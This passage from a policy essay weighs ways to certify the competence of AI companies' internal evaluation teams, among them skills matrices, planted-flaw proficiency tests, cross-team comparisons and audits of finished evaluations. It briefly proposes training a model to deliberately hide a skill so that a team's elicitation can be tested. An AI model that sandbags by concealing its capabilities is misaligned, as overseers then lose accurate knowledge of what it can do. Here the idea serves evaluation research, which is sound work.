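The matrix ties each person to a task and a date, which a list of CVs doesn't do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar limit for outside evaluators. For example, an organisation approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms shouldn't automatically be allowed to assess cyber capabilities.

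An empty row is useful information too. A blank beside live monitoring, for example, might have alerted Anthropic before the incidents of July 2026.

The scoring rule has two names because it takes two kinds of knowledge. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own software for checking safety benchmarks. In one case it could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong, which a careful engineer should notice. But if a program for a test of social bias treats the stereotyped sentence as the right answer, it runs without errors, and only someone who knows what the test is for will see the mistake.

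An official can check that every row has a name and compare the names with the records of who launched the runs. But the company, like an accredited laboratory, sets its own standards and could make them easy to meet. It could also name its best engineer in eight rows while junior colleagues do the work. At least some of the evidence has to come from outside the company.

### An evaluation with hidden faults

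A proficiency test is one source of outside evidence. An organiser takes a complete evaluation, with its tasks, code, logs and draft report, and plants 20 defects in it. For example, some test questions have leaked into the model's training data, the scorer accepts wrong answers, the elicitation is weak, and the report draws firm conclusions from too few runs. To pass, the team must find at least 16 of the defects within a week, using its usual tools.

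If a team finds each defect with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

Σ C(20, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>20−k</sup>, added up for k = 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k defects out of 20. The table gives the result for four teams, along with two shorter versions of the test.

| Chance of finding each defect | 20 defects, pass mark 16 | 10 defects, pass mark 8 | 10 defects, pass mark 9 |
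|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 68% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 38% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 17% | 5% |

With 20 defects, the test separates a very good team from a poor one. Using 10 defects instead more than triples the poor team's chance of passing. Raising the pass mark to 9 on the shorter test brings that chance back to 5%, but then about a quarter of very good teams fail. None of the versions is much use for judging a team in the middle. If the poor team gets three tries, with new defects each time, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 15% on the 20-defect test and 42% on the 10-defect test with a pass mark of 8.

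All these figures assume that finding one defect doesn't affect the chance of finding the next, which is unlikely. Suppose the test has five defects of each of the four types, and a team either knows how to look for a type or doesn't. A team that misses one type finds only 15 defects, too few to pass, so it has to know all four. A team with a 0.9 chance of knowing each type now passes only 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>), and one with a 0.6 chance passes 13% of the time. Both kinds of error have increased because the test in effect has only four questions. Real teams probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

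Some evidence suggests that detection depends more on the flaw than on luck. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor looked for flaws that researchers had planted in models that predict patients' outcomes. Eight of the flaws reversed the effect of a patient characteristic, such as age. The auditor found seven of these in all three runs and the eighth in none.

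If only four of the 20 defects concerned elicitation, a team that knew nothing about elicitation could pass by finding the other 16. An organiser should therefore set a minimum for each type of defect as well as an overall minimum.

Many of the defects can come from real evaluations. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government institutes tested two models on hacking tasks. One prompt mentioned a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

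The same exercise contains a good decoy. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder tasks, but doubling the token budget made almost no difference, so a team that reported the budget as too small would be raising a false alarm. The test has to penalise false alarms, or a team could pass by reporting everything as a defect. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, does this by showing an AI judge each faulty step and, separately, the same step without the fault. The judge gets credit only if it flags the faulty version and not the correct one.

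The pass mark is harder to justify than the arithmetic, because nobody knows how many planted defects a good AI evaluation team finds. Experts in other fields can find few. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent papers containing deliberate errors to 607 reviewers at the medical journal BMJ. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine major errors in the first paper. A team that did no better would have practically no chance of finding 16 out of 20 defects. An organiser would have to try the test on teams with a strong record before setting a pass mark.

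Finding faults in someone else's evaluation is also easier than running a good one. Li and colleagues introduced one of their bugs while fixing another, and caught it only because they inspected detailed outputs after a rerun. A better test would have the team repair the evaluation and then check the repaired version. An organiser could test elicitation directly by training a model to hide a skill it is known to have and seeing how much of the skill the team recovers. The organiser would know how well the model can really perform, although a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to bring out than one that only needs better tools.

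### Several teams, one model

A rule could instead require a company's team to measure a model that other teams are also measuring, and to explain any differences in their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how American, British and Singaporean institutes did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 in autumn 2024.

The Singaporean, American and British teams' scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Singapore's original score of 89.9% would not have looked wrong on its own, but after the corrections it rose to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

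On a reading test, the American team got 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. This time the teams had deliberately used different prompts. The Americans had the model reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a scaffold can raise every model's score equally, leaving the ranking unchanged, and still alter a decision that depends on a threshold. Teams therefore have to compare their scores as well as their rankings of the models.

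A scaffold can have a large effect on a model's score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that difference could be chance, though, because each comparison used only 15 tasks.

A rule should reward teams for explaining differences between their results, since rewarding agreement would encourage them to copy one another's settings. Each team would record its method in advance, run the whole evaluation and only then exchange logs. If a team attributed its lower score to its token budget, it would have to show that a larger budget closes the gap.

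According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models in 2025. This was a step towards comparing the two teams' skill, but a comparison would require both to answer the same question about the same model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the idea some support, as one of its recitals recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. But companies are unlikely to show competitors an unreleased model, so the comparison would usually involve an older one, on which elicitation may work differently.

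Taking part in a joint exercise isn't always evidence of competence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of ten member institutes in the international network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating results to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. It may well be able to, but these exercises don't show whether it can.

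### Judging the finished evaluation

The last option places no conditions on the team. A 19-year-old without qualifications could run the evaluation if outsiders can reproduce the result and experts accept the reasoning. This option comes closest to what the public needs, a sound evaluation.

Reproduction depends on good records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact code version and all settings. The reviewers also need to know what the team intended. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, has companies state which score would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they registered that threshold in advance.

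Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes evaluations and evaluations that have drawn credible complaints. It would accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. If a conclusion lacked support, the evaluator would have to pay for more analysis or testing. Their proposal is meant for independent evaluators, but the AI Office could treat a company's internal evaluations the same way.

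A successful rerun can repeat the original team's mistakes. If the team set the token budget too low, an outsider who uses the same budget will get the same low score. Li and colleagues warn that readers can't see many faults from the reported numbers, so a reviewer has to change something, for example by doubling the budget or writing a new scorer. This takes a lot of compute, since ten attempts of 100 million tokens each use a billion tokens for a single range.

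Reviews are also hard to time. A review after release comes too late to prevent the first harm, and the company may change the model during a pre-release review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and calls for findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

The reviewers must be competent too, so this option moves the question of qualifications to a different group. There would be fewer of them, however, and they could take the planted-flaw test, which suits a reviewer's work better than an internal team's.

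### The options side by side

| Requirement | What it measures | Can an outsider check it? | Cost | How a company could game it | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Past research training and, indirectly, ability | Yes, in minutes | Tiny for the regulator, years for the candidate | Add a doctorate holder who does little of the work | Capable people without one, if it is compulsory |
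| Skills matrix | Whether someone is responsible for each task | The names, yes; their skill, only with outside evidence | A few days of staff time | Set easy standards or name people who don't do the work | Almost nobody |
| Planted-flaw test | Ability to find known kinds of fault | Yes, if the answers stay secret | Moderate, mostly for writing new tests | Obtain the answers or send only its best people | Good designers who are poor at finding faults |
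| Comparison between teams | Ability to measure a model and explain differences | Yes, from shared code and logs | High, since every team needs staff and computing power | Copy another team's settings | Teams without computing power or access to the model |
| Checks on the finished evaluation | Quality of one evaluation | Largely, though reviewers may disagree | Moderate for a review, high for a full rerun | Leave failed runs out of the records | Nobody in advance |

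A doctorate is by far the easiest qualification to check. Of the other options, only the planted-flaw test would let a regulator find out what an individual team can do before the evaluation.

### Objections to testing performance

Tests go out of date quickly. An organiser who wrote a test in early 2026 would probably not have included an invented company that shares its name with a real website, because nobody had yet seen a model attack the real one. Li and colleagues point out that an organiser must already know which faults to plant. A pass therefore shows that a team can find known kinds of fault, and the organiser has to add new ones after each incident. Kalkar and colleagues mention a privacy certificate that professionals renew every two years as a possible example, but a two-year cycle would be too slow for elicitation.

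Teams may also train for the test. Some of that training would help, since a team that practises checking whether targets reset will run better evaluations. But the effect may be small. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled ten studies of training for peer reviewers and found that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Leaked answers are a more serious threat, because if 60 teams receive the same files over a year, somebody will probably talk. The organiser could vary the defects, but it would then have to keep the versions equally hard. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping test cases into routine work where feasible, so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. Inside a company, however, a manager who wants the team to pass would have to know.

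AI tools can already find some of the flaws in benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an AI auditor that found 12 defects in one scientific benchmark, all of which the benchmark's makers confirmed. On another benchmark, its findings exactly matched 83.3% of the experts' revisions. A team could run such a tool on the planted-flaw test and hand in its answers.

There is little reason to ban a tool from the test if the team will use the same tool in its real work. The organiser should focus on the defects the tool misses. In *EngTrace*, four AI judges labelled at most about a third of the planted conceptual errors as errors. Newer models probably do better, but the organiser can keep choosing defects that current tools miss. A team that relies on one tool also makes less independent mistakes, so its result depends more on which defects happen to be in the test.

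*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a test of office skills that offers another remedy. In one format, software inserts errors into an AI assistant's draft, and the candidate has to check it. In another, the candidate does a piece of work with the assistant, then answers questions about that work with the assistant switched off. Assessors could similarly use any tool for a week, then spend an hour explaining, without one, why they trusted the scorer.

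Someone has to write and pay for the tests, but they needn't be expensive. If a year's tests cost €300,000, each team would pay €5,000 if 60 teams shared the cost, or €15,000 if 20 did. Either amount is trivial compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Who controls the money matters more. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a security to another rating agency if the first one refused it a top rating. To stop AI companies from shopping for evaluators in the same way, Kalkar and colleagues would have them pay into a fund whose separate administrator chooses and pays the evaluators. Two of the group work at an evaluation company that could gain from a larger market, but the rating agency precedent is still a good argument for the fund.

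New laws in Illinois and California may give somebody a reason to develop an alternative to degree requirements, because officials in both states will need some way to decide who is qualified. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual outside audits by qualified professionals. California has created a state designation for verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods.

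The shortage of teams mainly affects comparisons between teams, since a test with known answers works even for one team. Two teams can explain why their scores differ, but two scores aren't enough to show what a normal team achieves, and it would be easy to guess which company had done badly.

None of these requirements makes assessors independent of their employer. A team that finds all 20 defects in a test may find the same fault in its own company's evaluation and come under pressure to leave it out of the report because it might delay a product launch. The test doesn't show whether assessors would resist that pressure, since they have to report defects to pass. A skilled team would also be better at hiding how it produced a reassuring result, if it wanted one. Kalkar and colleagues warn that even for outside evaluators, neither organisational separation nor professional credentials are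 sufficient protection against bias. A competence requirement for internal teams therefore has to be combined with external evaluation.

### Combining them

The skills matrix suits a combined rule because it allows several kinds of evidence. The rule could read: "For each stage of the evaluation, the provider shall name a person and give dated evidence of that person's competence." Evidence could include a planted-flaw test, a comparison with another team, an earlier evaluation that outsiders reproduced, or a relevant degree, publication or job.

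Credentials would be enough for some rows. A doctorate in virology is reasonable evidence that someone can judge advice on growing a virus, and a practical test would be hard to arrange. For elicitation, scoring and reading transcripts, the rule could require at least one piece of evidence from the person's performance in the past year. The virologist could then join the biological team immediately, but the company would need someone else with a recent result in elicitation. The penetration tester without a degree would not need a memo about "equivalent" experience.

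The AI Office could also sample finished evaluations, choosing more from companies whose teams had weak or outdated evidence. Comparisons between teams are too expensive to require every time, so it might be best to reserve them for models close to a threshold, where a few points could change the decision.

Europe could begin without rewriting the Code. Its list of qualifications is only indicative, so the AI Office could announce that it will accept a recent practical test result as evidence equal to a listed qualification. In the first year, organisers could run the planted-flaw test without a pass mark, to learn which flaws are too easy to find and how well good teams perform.

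If the organisers also recorded each participant's degrees and experience, they would start to collect the data that both the Code's drafters and Microsoft lacked. The data would take a while to become informative, because with 60 team scores, a correlation between doctorates and results would have to reach about 0.25 to stand out from chance. To detect a correlation of 0.10, the figure from general hiring research, the organisers would need to score about 400 people individually.
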